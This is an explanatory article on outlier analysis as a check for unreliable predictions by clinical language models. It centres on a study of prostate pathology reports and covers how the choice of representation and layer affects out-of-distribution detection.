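# Outlier analysis of clinical language models as a check for unreliable predictions

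## What outlier analysis of a clinical language model is

Outlier analysis of a clinical language model is a method for picking out the individual patient documents on which the model's answer deserves a second look. A clinical language model is a language model that developers have adapted to medical text, for instance to classify reports, pull facts out of notes, predict outcomes or answer questions. The model turns each document into a long list of numbers and predicts from that list. Outlier analysis compares the list, or the prediction, with those of a stated set of reference cases, normally the ones the model trained on, and sends the unusual documents to a clinician. (Other systems watch for unusual treatment decisions by doctors, which is a separate problem.)

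Outlier analysis exists because the usual measures of a model are averages. A classifier that gets 95% of test reports right gets one in twenty wrong, and the average doesn't identify which ones. Unusual cases are a reasonable place to look first, but they aren't necessarily errors, and much of the difficulty in this subject comes from treating them as if they were.

### One pathology report, from text to prediction

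*Diagnosing Transformers* (Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2023) includes an anonymised report from the University of California, San Francisco, on a prostate that surgeons removed because of cancer. The report records tumour in both lobes, an estimated tumour volume of 3.5 ml and a Gleason score of 4 + 3 = 7, which appears again in the final diagnosis at the end. Gleason grades run from 1 to 5 and measure how aggressive a tumour looks under the microscope. The first number in the score is the primary grade and the second is the secondary grade. The classifier has to read the report and output the primary grade as 3, 4 or 5, and the correct output for this report is 4.

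Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000, and replaces each with its number in that vocabulary. It also adds a classification token, which doesn't represent any word in the text. The San Francisco reports average 471 tokens and the models accept at most 512, so the software cuts off the ends of longer reports.

The model then replaces each token number with a vector of 768 numbers and passes these vectors through twelve layers. In each layer, the model updates each token's vector using information from the other tokens, so by the last layer the "4" in the Gleason score has a quite different vector from the "4" in "slide b4". The classification token's vector, which draws on the whole text, serves as the report's representation, also called its embedding. The classifier in *Deep learning to automate the labelling of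 head MRI datasets* instead uses an extra module to combine the vectors of all the words into one. The term "representation" is therefore ambiguous unless the layer and the rule for combining tokens are specified.

A final linear layer turns the representation $h$ into one raw score, or logit, per label, $z = Wh + b$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

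Suppose the logits for grades 3, 4 and 5 are 0.5, 4.0 and −1.0 (invented numbers). The corresponding probabilities are 0.03, 0.96 and 0.01. The model predicts grade 4 with a softmax confidence (the probability of the predicted label) of 0.96.

Outlier analysis does not work well on models that have only been pre-trained on general or biomedical text. Hsu's group therefore fine-tuned the models, training them further on reports with known grades. As fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct label, it also groups reports with the same grade into clusters. These clusters make it possible to identify a new report as unusual.

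### Four properties that come apart

An outlier score is a number that rises as a case becomes more unusual, and a case whose score passes a set threshold gets a flag. The aim is to flag unreliable predictions, those with a raised chance of being wrong for whatever reason. Four different properties tend to blur together at this point:

- an outlying representation, which lies far from the representations of the reference cases
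- an uncertain prediction, in which the probabilities spread over several labels
- an out-of-distribution (OOD) case, which comes from a different population or process than the training data
- a wrong prediction, which disagrees with the truth

Software can compute distances and probabilities as soon as a report arrives. A report's origin is sometimes on record, but a gradual change in the patient population may go unnoticed for months. People can tell that a prediction is wrong only after checking it.

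Each property can occur without the other three. The following cases are made up, but nothing in them is far-fetched.

- A report from the same hospital describes a rare tumour variant at great length and then plainly states 4 + 3. Its representation is far from everything in the training set. The model answers 4 with a confidence of 0.97 and is right.
- A report gives only the total score of 7 and leaves the order of the two grades to be worked out from the tumour volumes. The training set has dozens like it, so the representation has close neighbours. The model puts 0.54 on grade 4 and 0.45 on grade 3, and 4 is right.
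- A hospital in another state adopts the same reporting form. Its patients and pathologists are new to the model, but its reports read just like the old ones, and the model handles them confidently and correctly.
- A typist turns 4 + 3 into 3 + 4 throughout an otherwise ordinary report. The model answers 3 with a confidence of 0.98. The tumour's primary grade is 4, and no method that reads only the text could have caught it.

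An unusual representation need not affect the model's output, because softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With three labels, those differences depend on the representation along at most two directions, so a report can lie any distance out in the remaining 766 directions without changing the probabilities. If a report is unusual because it lies far out on the grade-4 side of the boundary, the model's confidence is higher.

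In experiments, uncertainty measures have missed some inputs that fall outside a model's task. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) tested four models on descriptions of migraine and stomach trouble, which fitted none of the six symptom classes they had to choose from. Equal probabilities across the six classes would have given an entropy (a measure of how widely probabilities spread) of 2.58 bits. Probabilities taken from the logits gave 1.0 to 2.1 bits, so the models still favoured some of the wrong classes. In *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, the uncertainty threshold caught 78% of pathology slides from outside the lung-cancer task and classed predictions for the rest as confident.

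Distance in the representation can fail just as badly. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The classifier had not been trained to tell dogs from cats, so their representations overlapped. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case lies from a group's centre relative to the group's spread in each direction, separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. Li's group argue that a better formula won't fix this, because a classifier can show whether an image's features are atypical or its label uncertain, but neither is the same as the image coming from a different distribution than the training data.

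That argument is about finding OOD cases, but a clinician mostly wants to find errors. Failing to flag a new hospital's reports does no harm if the model reads them correctly. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, treated the two as separate problems. Softmax confidence helped with both, although its raw values were a poor guide. Their film-review classifier had an average confidence of 74% on the reviews it got wrong. On medical images, *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that distances between features were better for detecting OOD inputs, while confidence was better for detecting failures.

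### Why an unusual case might get a worse prediction

Outlier analysis is based on the idea of pointwise reliability, the degree of trust that one particular prediction is correct. *Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction* (Nicora, Rios and colleagues, 2022) splits this into two checks, taken from earlier work, and a case must pass both. Under the density principle, the new case must be close to the training data. Under the local fit principle, the model must have been accurate on the training cases nearest to the new one.

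One test of this method used tabular intensive-care records and a random forest (a classifier that pools many decision trees) that predicted death in hospital. The forest was trained only on men and tested on 3,166 patients, about 72% of whom were women. The two checks passed 1,424 predictions as reliable, and all of them were correct. Of the more than 1,700 that failed the checks, about 27% were wrong, so failing did indicate a higher risk of error, though most of these predictions were still right. The perfect score among passed predictions is less impressive because the forest was a weak model that mostly predicted survival and recognised only 31 of 478 deaths. The checks also passed nearly the same share of predictions for women (44%) as for men (47%), even though the forest had been trained only on men.

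For a language model there are three separate reasons to expect trouble with an outlier, and each rests on its own assumptions.

Most people attribute unreliable predictions to scarcity, since a model has little to go on where it has seen few similar patients. Myers, Ng and colleagues (2020) tested a version of this idea in *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models*, using the GRACE score, which estimates the risk of death within six months of an acute coronary syndrome. They built a second risk estimate from summary statistics of the same training data and measured how much it differed from GRACE for each patient. *Toward Clinically Useful AI*, the team's plain-language account, reports that GRACE performed close to random guessing for the 1% of patients for whom the two estimates differed most. It attributes this to such patients being poorly represented in the data. That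 explanation is plausible, but the disagreement doesn't measure how many similar patients were in the data. The second estimate assumed that patient characteristics follow a bell-shaped distribution, so it could also differ from GRACE where that assumption fits badly.

Applying the scarcity argument to text assumes that reports with nearby representations are clinically alike and that the model's rule becomes unreliable away from the training data. The dog images show how the first assumption can fail. A simulation by Nicora and colleagues shows how the second can fail. They moved a group of cases away from the training data, and the classifier misclassified only those that landed on the wrong side of its boundary.

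Input can also be faulty or incomplete. The sample prostate report states its Gleason score twice, so cutting off the end would do little harm. A report that gives the grade only in the final diagnosis could lose it altogether when the software cuts the text at 512 tokens. The classifier would still output 3, 4 or 5, because it has no label for "not stated" and its probabilities have to add up to one. The outlier score helps here only if the fault noticeably changes the representation and such faults are rare in the training set. *Using ensembles and distillation to optimize the deployment of deep learning models* explains that cancer pathology reports often describe specimens from several organs, while annotators assign a single cancer site to the whole document. A model trained on thousands of these reports is unlikely to give another one a high outlier score.

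The remaining reason is that an outlying report may lie between classes. A report in the gap between the grade-3 and grade-4 clusters is outlying, and it is also close to the line where the model changes its answer. Errors do concentrate in such places. In *Ordinal sentiment classification in cancer support forums*, the best models' mistakes fell mostly between neighbouring categories such as "negative" and "very negative". But this reason assumes that the gap is nearly empty. If borderline reports are common, each has many neighbours, and a distance score will not mark them as outliers. Softmax confidence or a local fit check would then work better.

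The remedy depends on which reason applies. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data and knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. More training reports should help with a rare tumour, but they will not help with a report that two pathologists would read differently or one whose last page is missing.

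A low outlier score does not guarantee that a prediction is reliable. Myers and colleagues point out that their score is zero whenever the two risk estimates agree, which can happen even when a patient's recorded characteristics provide almost no information about the outcome.

### Outlier dimensions are something else

Researchers also use the word "outlier" for a language model's outlier dimensions, which are positions in the representation where the model produces extreme values for almost any text. In a table with one row per report and one column for each of the 768 positions, an outlier dimension is an unusual column, whereas outlier analysis looks for unusual rows.

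Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, found two outlier dimensions in the widely used BERT-base model, at positions 308 and 381. The model depends on them, since switching both off raised its error on a word-guessing task (cross-entropy loss) from 2.30 to 4.53, while switching off random pairs left it at 2.31. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, counted between 4 and 38 in the last layer of each of eight newer models and traced them, in most of those models, to a mechanism that favours common words. "Massive activations" are rarer and larger still. They occur at particular tokens, and *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes them as hundreds or thousands of times the typical size and largely the same from one input to the next. All of these outliers are properties of the model and give no information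 about a particular patient.

They can still get in the way of a search for unusual patients. A column that is exactly 8,000 for every report becomes zero once the analyst subtracts the average, but one that varies by 1% around 8,000 still moves by 80, far more than any column whose values stay between −1 and 1. Such columns can therefore dominate the principal components, the directions along which a set of representations varies most. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in one Qwen model, and in models of this kind one or two components covered 50 to 90% of the variance in the middle layers. An analyst who looks for odd reports along those components may mostly be looking at a quirk of the model.

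### Where the method comes from

The idea is much older than language models. A formula from 1970 set the point at which a classifier should refuse to answer, given the penalty for refusing, and in 1992 Leonard, Kramer and Ungar described a neural network that computed its own reliability. In deep learning, Hendrycks and Gimpel made softmax confidence the standard baseline in 2016, and two years later Lee and colleagues introduced the Mahalanobis score, which Li and colleagues later criticised. The clinical work of Myers and colleagues and Nicora and colleagues used tables of patient characteristics. Work on text came later, and only about 16% of the papers in *From admission to discharge*, a review of language processing in hospitals, dealt with trustworthiness. In 2023, Hsu and colleagues extended the idea to fine-tuned clinical language models by extracting the outlying prostate reports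 and asking a urologist what was odd about them. Vazhentsev and colleagues then broadly compared distance and confidence scores on medical text, using them for selective prediction, in which the model answers some cases and leaves the rest to a person.

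## A worked case: outliers among prostate pathology reports

The prostate reports from San Francisco come from a study designed to test whether a language model classifies pathology reports better after pre-training on medical text, not to catch wrong predictions. Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues released the first version, *An Investigation into the Effects of Pre-training Data Distributions*, in 2023. By the time they presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in May 2024, they had turned their methods into a framework called SUFO, named after its four parts: supervised probing, unsupervised similarity analysis, feature dynamics and outlier analysis, which is the part relevant here.

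### The reports and the models

The corpus consists of 2,907 reports on prostates removed between 2001 and 2018. Hsu and colleagues defined four classification tasks on these reports: primary Gleason grade, secondary Gleason grade, margin status, and whether the tumour had invaded the seminal vesicles, a pair of glands next to the prostate. Margin status is positive if tumour reaches the inked outer surface of the removed prostate.

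Most of the labels are imbalanced. The primary grade is the most imbalanced, with grade 3 in 67% of reports, grade 4 in 30% and grade 5 in only 3%. About a quarter of margins are positive, and 13% of reports record seminal vesicle invasion. The team had already dropped reports with grade 2 or no assignable grade on a doctor's advice. Together, these made up less than 2% of the corpus.

The team used 71% of the reports for training, 18% for choosing the best version of each model and 11% for the final test. At those proportions, the training set would have about 60 reports with primary grade 5 and the test set would have nine or ten. To stop the models from ignoring rare labels, the team sampled reports with those labels more often during fine-tuning.

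All five models have 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and nearly the same design, so differences between them should come mostly from their pre-training text. PubMed is an index of biomedical papers, and MIMIC-III is a collection of intensive-care records from a hospital in Boston.

| Model | Pre-training text | Macro F1, primary grade | Accuracy on grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
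| BERT | Books and Wikipedia | 0.858 | 1.00 |
| TNLR | A larger general collection with news and web pages | 0.763 | 1.00 |
| BioBERT | BERT's text, then PubMed abstracts | 0.933 | 0.94 |
| Clinical BioBERT | BioBERT's text, then MIMIC-III notes | 0.959 | 1.00 |
| PubMedBERT | PubMed abstracts only | 0.770 | 0.67 |

The F1 score for a grade combines the share of that grade's reports that the model finds with the share of its predictions of that grade that are correct. Macro F1 is the plain average over the grades, so the nine or ten grade-5 reports count as much as the two hundred or so with grade 3. BERT and TNLR can therefore find every grade-5 report and still have a low macro F1. If a model finds all nine but wrongly labels nine other reports grade 5, its F1 for that grade is only 0.67.

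The models scored similarly on the other three tasks. For example, they scored between 0.975 and 0.995 on the secondary grade, where the rarest label is almost three times as common.

### The three analyses before the outliers

Supervised probing measures how much information about the labels a representation holds before fine-tuning. Hsu and colleagues froze each pre-trained model and trained only the final linear layer. Averaged over the four tasks, PubMedBERT then scored 0.494 and BERT 0.493, whereas the fine-tuned models scored 0.913 to 0.959. A BERT with random weights scored 0.421, better than TNLR. On the primary grade, the frozen TNLR scored 0.271, and a classifier that predicted 3 for every report would score about 0.27.

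PubMedBERT came first, but it led a model trained on books and Wikipedia by only 0.001. That is very thin support for the study's interpretation that PubMedBERT's pre-trained representations hold the most useful information for these tasks. The probe does clearly show that the models' pre-trained representations are nearly useless for predicting a Gleason grade, so any structure the outlier analysis later finds must come from fine-tuning.

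The similarity analysis shows where fine-tuning changes the network. For each task, the team took 1,000 random reports, computed the distance between every pair in both the pre-trained and fine-tuned models, and correlated the two sets of distances. A high correlation means that reports that were close together before fine-tuning are still close together afterwards. The earliest layers barely changed, and the changes grew from the middle layers to the last. Clinical BioBERT changed least on average and TNLR most.

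To study feature dynamics, the team plotted the reports at each of the twelve layers and at thirteen points during fine-tuning, from the first pass through the training data to the twenty-fifth. In the plots, the grades start as one cloud and then separate, sooner in the models with biomedical pre-training. The team also measured perplexity, which is lower when a pre-trained model is better at guessing words in the reports. PubMedBERT had the lowest perplexity (1.103) and TNLR the highest (1.115). This ordering fits the claim that pre-training on text closer to the reports helps, but the range is tiny, and PubMedBERT splits text using a different vocabulary from the other four models, so its figure isn't strictly comparable.

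### How the procedure picks out a report

The outlier analysis depends on a result that Hsu and colleagues call sparsification. After fine-tuning, they took the 768 numbers that represent each report's classification token in the last layer and computed the principal components across reports. The first two components covered 95% of the variance on average across models and tasks, so a scatterplot of those two shows nearly all of the variation between reports.

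Outlier dimensions can also produce components with high variance, so the team tested whether the model's answers depended on those two. They restored the components one at a time, leaving the two largest until last, and measured the model's classification performance at each step. Performance rose sharply at steps 767 and 768, when the two largest were restored, which shows that the model's answers depend on them.

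The extraction then goes as follows:

1. Place every training report on the scatterplot.
2. Look along the first component alone and find the stretches where reports bunch together. Do the same for the second component.
3. Cross the two sets of stretches, which gives a grid of rectangles.
4. Count the reports in each rectangle and keep the two or three fullest.
5. Call every report outside those rectangles an outlier.

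Suppose a hypothetical set of 2,025 training reports clusters in three ranges along the first component (−3 to −1, 0 to 1, and 4 to 5) and two along the second (−1 to 0.5, and 8 to 10). Pairing each range on the first component with each range on the second gives six rectangles. One has 1,340 reports, mostly grade 3. Another has 600, mostly grade 4, and a third has 55, mostly grade 5. The remaining three have four, two and none, and 24 reports lie outside every rectangle. If the analyst keeps the three fullest rectangles, the other 30 reports are outliers. A report at 2.5 on the first component is one of them because it lies between the grade-3 and grade-4 groups.

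If the analyst keeps only two rectangles, the 55 reports in the third also become outliers, nearly all of them just because their grade is rare. Keeping as many rectangles as there are labels avoids this if each label forms exactly one cluster, but not if the model splits grade 4 into two clusters that are both larger than the grade-5 cluster.

The procedure is easy to explain to a clinician, which was one of its main aims, but it is crude. It doesn't rank the outliers, so a report just outside a rectangle counts the same as one very far away. It also ignores labels. If a grade-4 report lands in the middle of the grade-3 rectangle, the procedure does not flag it, although this is the kind of confident mistake a hospital would most want to find.

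### What the urologist found

A urologist then reviewed the outliers. Hsu and colleagues call an outlier "hard" if the urologist also found it difficult to classify, and they sorted the hard outliers into five types.

**Wrongly labelled reports** have an incorrect annotation in the dataset. In the study's example, no Gleason score could be assigned, perhaps because earlier treatment had altered the tissue, but the dataset listed the report under an ordinary grade. The team had meant to remove such reports but missed this one because of the wrong label.

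**Inconsistent reports** give different values for the same item in two places, such as one primary grade in the summary and another in the final diagnosis. No classifier can determine from the text alone which value is correct.

Reports with several sources of information contain many values, only one of which is the answer. One report scored five tumour nodules separately and then combined those scores into a composite score. To get the secondary grade right, a model has to distinguish the composite score from the five nodule scores.

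**Unreported or truncated reports** lack the answer altogether, because the pathologist never recorded it or because the text lost its end before it entered the database. (This is a different fault from the 512-token limit, which cuts the text later, on its way into the model.)

**Boundary reports** need some interpretation. One gave a combined Gleason score of 7, and the reader had to work out that it meant 3 + 4. A sample report in the study's appendix suggests how a person might do that. It records a total score of 7, with 40% of the tumour volume in patterns above 3. Most of the tumour is therefore pattern 3, which makes 3 the primary grade. The sample also states both grades, but in a boundary report the reader would have to infer them.

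| Type of hard outlier | BERT | TNLR | BioBERT | Clinical BioBERT | PubMedBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labelled | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Inconsistent | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Several sources | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unreported or truncated | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Boundary | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 11 |

The columns add up to 34 outliers, but there may be fewer distinct reports because the same report can be an outlier for two models. Half of the 34 have faults in the record (a wrong label, a contradiction or a missing answer), and the rest are sound reports that are awkward to read.

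None of the five types is a rare kind of patient or tumour, probably because the list was drawn from reports the urologist found hard. A report on a rare tumour that clearly states its grade might well be an outlier, but the urologist would have had no trouble with it.

The types match what people who work with such documents describe. The researcher Ghulam Rasool told The Pathologist in 2026 that pathology reports were never designed as databases, and that a tumour's site or stage may be explicit in one report, implied in the next and scattered over several sections in a third. The last two cases resemble the boundary reports and the reports with several sources, so another hospital would plausibly find similar types, though probably in different proportions.

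The right response to a hard outlier depends heavily on its type. If the label is wrong, the model may have been right, and the dataset needs correcting. If the grade is missing, the model's answer is a guess even when it is correct, and someone has to ask the pathologist. If it is a boundary report, a careful reading is enough.

### Why PubMedBERT came first and last

PubMedBERT had the most hard outliers, 11, and the lowest accuracy on the rarest primary grade, 0.67. These results seem at first to conflict, because a model that separates strange reports from normal ones well should also represent the reports well.

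Hsu and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. The sampling scheme makes this plausible. If the weights evened out the three grades exactly, each of the 60 or so grade-5 reports would appear about eleven times in every pass through the training data, and a typical grade-3 report once every two passes. Over as many as 25 passes, a model could more or less memorize the grade-5 reports.

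All five models faced the same sampling, though, and the other four got almost every grade-5 test report right. The team's explanation is that general text in pre-training makes a model more resistant to overfitting, and PubMedBERT is the only one of the five pre-trained without any. To check this, they compared PubMedBERT with Clinical BioBERT on MedNLI, a set of paired clinical sentences where the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. With equal classes, PubMedBERT reached 83% accuracy and Clinical BioBERT 73%. When the team changed the class shares to 67%, 30% and 3%, as with the primary grade, PubMedBERT fell to 71% and Clinical BioBERT rose to 76%.

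That supports the general claim that uneven classes hurt PubMedBERT more, but the details don't match the prostate reports as well. On the 3% class, both models got only 4% right. The gap came from the 30% class, where PubMedBERT got 34% right and Clinical BioBERT 62%. In the prostate reports, PubMedBERT did reasonably well on the 30% class (92%) and failed on the smallest one. That 0.67 also reflects about three mistakes in nine or ten reports, so one mistake more or less would move it by about ten points.

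The hard outliers the study points to are reports with a missing answer. PubMedBERT found five, Clinical BioBERT found three, and the other models found one or none. Hsu's team conclude that PubMedBERT and Clinical BioBERT extract more comprehensive medical features, which makes a report without the expected information stand out.

BioBERT is a problem for this account. It also had biomedical pre-training, but it found only two hard outliers, the fewest of any model. The study attributes this to the lack of clinical notes in BioBERT's pre-training text. But PubMedBERT was not pre-trained on clinical notes either, and it found the most. TNLR, which had no medical pre-training, found hard outliers of all five types, as PubMedBERT did. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 version's claim that models with in-domain pre-training find a more diverse set of difficult reports.

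The urologist may also have found more difficult reports for some models simply because those models had looser clusters, which left more reports outside the rectangles to review. PubMedBERT's 11 difficult reports might come from 20 outliers or from 200. The procedure would be very good at finding difficult reports if the total were 20, but would mostly waste the clinician's time if it were 200. The study doesn't report the total number of outliers for any model, so readers can't tell which is closer to the truth.

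The two results measure different things on different data. The hard outliers are training reports whose text is wrong or awkward in some way. The 0.67 comes from test reports with a rare grade, which a report can state clearly. Clinical BioBERT found eight hard outliers and classified every grade-5 report correctly, so there is no general trade-off between finding hard outliers and getting rare grades right. Choosing a model by its number of hard outliers would be a mistake.

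### What the study leaves untested

The most important limit is that the outliers came from the training set. Each model had been trained on those reports and their labels, often over many passes, and fine-tuning had pulled each report towards the cluster for its label. The outliers are the reports that were still outside the rectangles at the end. A new report has not been through this process, so its position on the scatterplot may mean something different. The natural way to check live predictions would be to draw the rectangles from training data and place new reports on the same plot, but the study's expert review doesn't test this, so the procedure as it stands is closer to an audit of a dataset.

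Even as an audit, outlier analysis will miss some wrong labels. Fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce wrong labels as much as right ones. If a model memorises a mislabelled report, the report moves into the cluster for its wrong label and stops being an outlier. The three mislabelled reports in the table are therefore ones that some model had not memorised, and the dataset may well contain others.

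The study also gives no error rate, so it doesn't show whether the models were wrong more often on outliers than on other reports. Anyone would need that comparison before treating an outlier as a warning. The urologist's judgement can't replace it, because a report may be hard for a person and easy for the model, or the reverse. If the 512-token limit cuts off the only mention of the grade, the model can only guess, but a urologist who reads the whole text will still find the case easy, so the report isn't counted as a hard outlier.

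The study also does not compare outlier analysis with softmax confidence, and its sparsification result makes this omission more important. The restoration experiment suggests that the two directions that can change a three-label model's probabilities lie close to the first two principal components. If so, a report that falls between the grade-3 and grade-4 rectangles will usually have similar probabilities for the two grades, and a list of the least confident predictions would have found it without clustering. The rectangles would mainly help with reports that lie beyond the clusters on the side away from the boundary, where confidence is high. It is not known how many of the 34 reports were of this kind.

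The counts are also small. PubMedBERT had 11 hard outliers and BERT had 6, and 17 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about a third of the time, though the comparison is rough because both models saw the same reports. The difference between PubMedBERT's 11 and BioBERT's 2 is harder to put down to chance, but both of those models had biomedical pre-training. One clinician made the judgements, so the study can't show whether a second urologist would have found the same reports hard or sorted them in the same way. All the reports come from one hospital and concern one type of operation. Hsu and colleagues describe the work as limited in scale and say that applying the findings to other clinical tasks and models needs more research. They have published their code, so a hospital with its own labelled reports could repeat the analysis and count the errors.

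Most people would also no longer choose models of this size first. *Using consensus based reasoning and large language models to extract structured data* applied much newer models to surgical pathology reports. On brain, breast and lung reports from the Moffitt Cancer Center, accuracy was 94% for tumour grade and about 88% on average over the main items. These figures aren't comparable with the San Francisco ones because the cancers and tasks differ. Large language models usually write their answer as text instead of choosing from a few labels through a final linear layer. Without fine-tuning on labelled reports, there is no particular reason to expect their representations to form one tight cluster per grade, and SUFO's rectangles depend on such clusters.

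## Choosing which representation to measure

A twelve-layer model represents a 471-token report as 5,652 vectors, one for each token at each layer, and the model before fine-tuning produces another 5,652. An analyst has to choose among these vectors or combine them before computing an outlier score, and a report that is an obvious outlier in one representation can look ordinary in another. Nearly all the evidence on this choice comes from general text or images, and most of it concerns finding OOD cases, which is easier to test than finding wrong predictions.

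### The pre-trained or the fine-tuned model

Hsu and colleagues needed fine-tuned models because their procedure looks for clusters of reports with the same grade. If the aim is only to recognise text from a different source, fine-tuning can make this harder.

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, tested this with RoBERTa, a general-purpose model similar to BERT. Their familiar texts were newsgroup posts sorted by topic, and their outside texts came from seven other datasets, including RTE, a set of sentence pairs from news and Wikipedia. They measured how far each text lay from the training posts, first in the pre-trained model and then after ten passes of fine-tuning with each of three training objectives. They set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar texts, then counted how many outside texts it also accepted. With Mahalanobis distance, the pre-trained model wrongly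 accepted 0% of the RTE texts, and the best fine-tuned model wrongly accepted 24.8%.

The order reversed when the outside texts came from the same source as the training texts. Uppaal and colleagues treated some categories of a news dataset as familiar and held back the rest as unseen. Using the distance to the nearest training texts, they separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.816 for the pre-trained model and 0.925 for the fine-tuned model. With Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 0.550 for the pre-trained model, which is close to guessing, and 0.877 for the fine-tuned model.

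*Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports the same trade-off across eight pairs of datasets. The table gives the share of outside texts that each model wrongly accepted. All the results use Mahalanobis distance. The averages come from Chen's group and the results for single pairs come from Uppaal's.

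| Test | What is unusual | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts against RTE | Source and subject | 0% | 24.8% |
| Long film reviews against short ones | Source and style | 0.4% | 61.8% |
| Average of four pairs | Source and style | 29.9% | 81.0% |
| Unseen news categories | Class | 93.9% | 46.7% |
| Average of four pairs | Class | 70.7% | 33.9% |

The explanation is mostly geometric. In the pre-trained model, the newsgroup posts form a single tight cluster, with topic centres only about 1.5 degrees apart on average. After one pass of fine-tuning, the centres are about 91 degrees apart. Outside texts tend to land in the space that opens between the topics, where they are harder to tell from familiar texts. Fine-tuning has the opposite effect on an unseen news category, separating it from the familiar categories it was originally mixed in with.

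Fine-tuning can also discard information that distinguishes outliers from the training texts. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify short film reviews as positive or negative, and tested how well its representation still encoded sentence length and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Both became harder to recover as fine-tuning went on, and the model got worse at telling these reviews from a set of much longer ones. Length alone would nearly have separated the two sets, which averaged 19 and 230 tokens, but it isn't needed to classify opinions.

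That also makes the pre-trained model's near-perfect scores less impressive. On a harder pair, tweets and Wikipedia comments, it wrongly accepted 44% of outside texts in one direction and 74% in the other. The difference between prostate reports from two hospitals is probably more like the difference between tweets and Wikipedia comments than the difference between newsgroup posts and RTE sentences.

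Neither group tested clinical notes, so applying these results to clinical cases is an inference. If a radiology report ends up in the queue for the prostate classifier, its vocabulary and layout will be unlike anything in the training set. It should therefore stand out in the pre-trained model, but the fine-tuned model might place it between two grade clusters or even inside one. If a pathologist uses the prostate template to report a sarcoma, a different kind of tumour that has no Gleason grade, most of the words will be the usual ones, and the pre-trained model may well place the report among ordinary cases.

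The fine-tuned model should have a better chance of detecting the sarcoma, but it is less certain that Chen's findings apply here. A Gleason classifier is trained only to tell three grades apart, which doesn't force it to represent a sarcoma differently from all three. Even in Chen's two news datasets, the fine-tuned model wrongly accepted 58% and 64% of texts from unseen classes.

Stopping fine-tuning early is a partial remedy. With one of the training objectives, the AUROC for RTE was 0.955 after one pass and 0.919 after ten, while accuracy on the newsgroup topics rose from 81% to 86%. Training only a final layer preserves the pre-trained model's geometry, but accuracy then reached only about 61%.

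A hospital could also keep both models. Chen's group computed a distance in each, rescaled the two so that neither dominated, and averaged them. The combined score wrongly accepted 36.9% of texts with an unusual source or style and 36.1% of those from unseen classes. In each setting it was slightly worse than the better single model and far better than the worse one, so it seems a good choice when nobody knows which kind of unusual text to expect. It requires running a second model on every report. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a related method for large language models that compares how probable a text is under the pre-trained and fine-tuned versions.

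Newer models somewhat weaken the case for fine-tuning. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) tested a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters without fine-tuning it. On CLINC150, a set of requests to a digital assistant, the model separated unsupported requests from supported ones with an AUROC of 0.903, compared with 0.821 for the best older method that adapted BERT. The older method did better at separating film reviews from text from other sources, with an AUROC of 0.981 compared with 0.951 for Qwen3.

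Those older methods adapted BERT without using the labels of the requests. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) used the labels to fine-tune RoBERTa, which reached 0.984 on CLINC150. The two set-ups may differ in detail, but a much smaller model with labels did better than a large one without them. RoBERTa's remaining errors included requests close in meaning to a familiar class, such as asking to read a text message when the assistant could only send one. The sarcoma in a prostate template is similarly close to familiar cases.

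### The layer

Most analysts measure the last layer, because the model predicts from it. By that point the model may have dropped features that don't help with its task, and an unusual case may be unusual in those features.

In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) showed how much the choice of layer can matter on chest X-rays. They trained a network to recognise fluid around the lungs using only images without medical devices, then tested it on images of patients with pacemakers. Mahalanobis distance detected the pacemaker images with an AUROC of 0.571 at the last hidden layer and 0.751 at the best layer. When they trained a network only on men and tested it on women, the figures were 0.556 and 0.722.

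The best layer for pacemakers differed from the best layer for sex, and the researchers found each one by testing on the same images they wanted to detect. A hospital can't do that for a problem it hasn't seen yet. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports the same difficulty on other images. Some middle layers consistently beat the output, but which one works depends on what has changed. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) avoids relying on a single layer by selecting and merging several, with no further training. Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest running separate detectors at several depths, which catches more kinds of outliers but requires the hospital to set several thresholds.

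With text, moving the measurement by even one layer can change the results. RoBERTa's classification head starts with an extra layer. When Uppaal and colleagues measured after that layer instead of before it, their best fine-tuned model wrongly accepted 34.7% of RTE texts, up from 24.8%.

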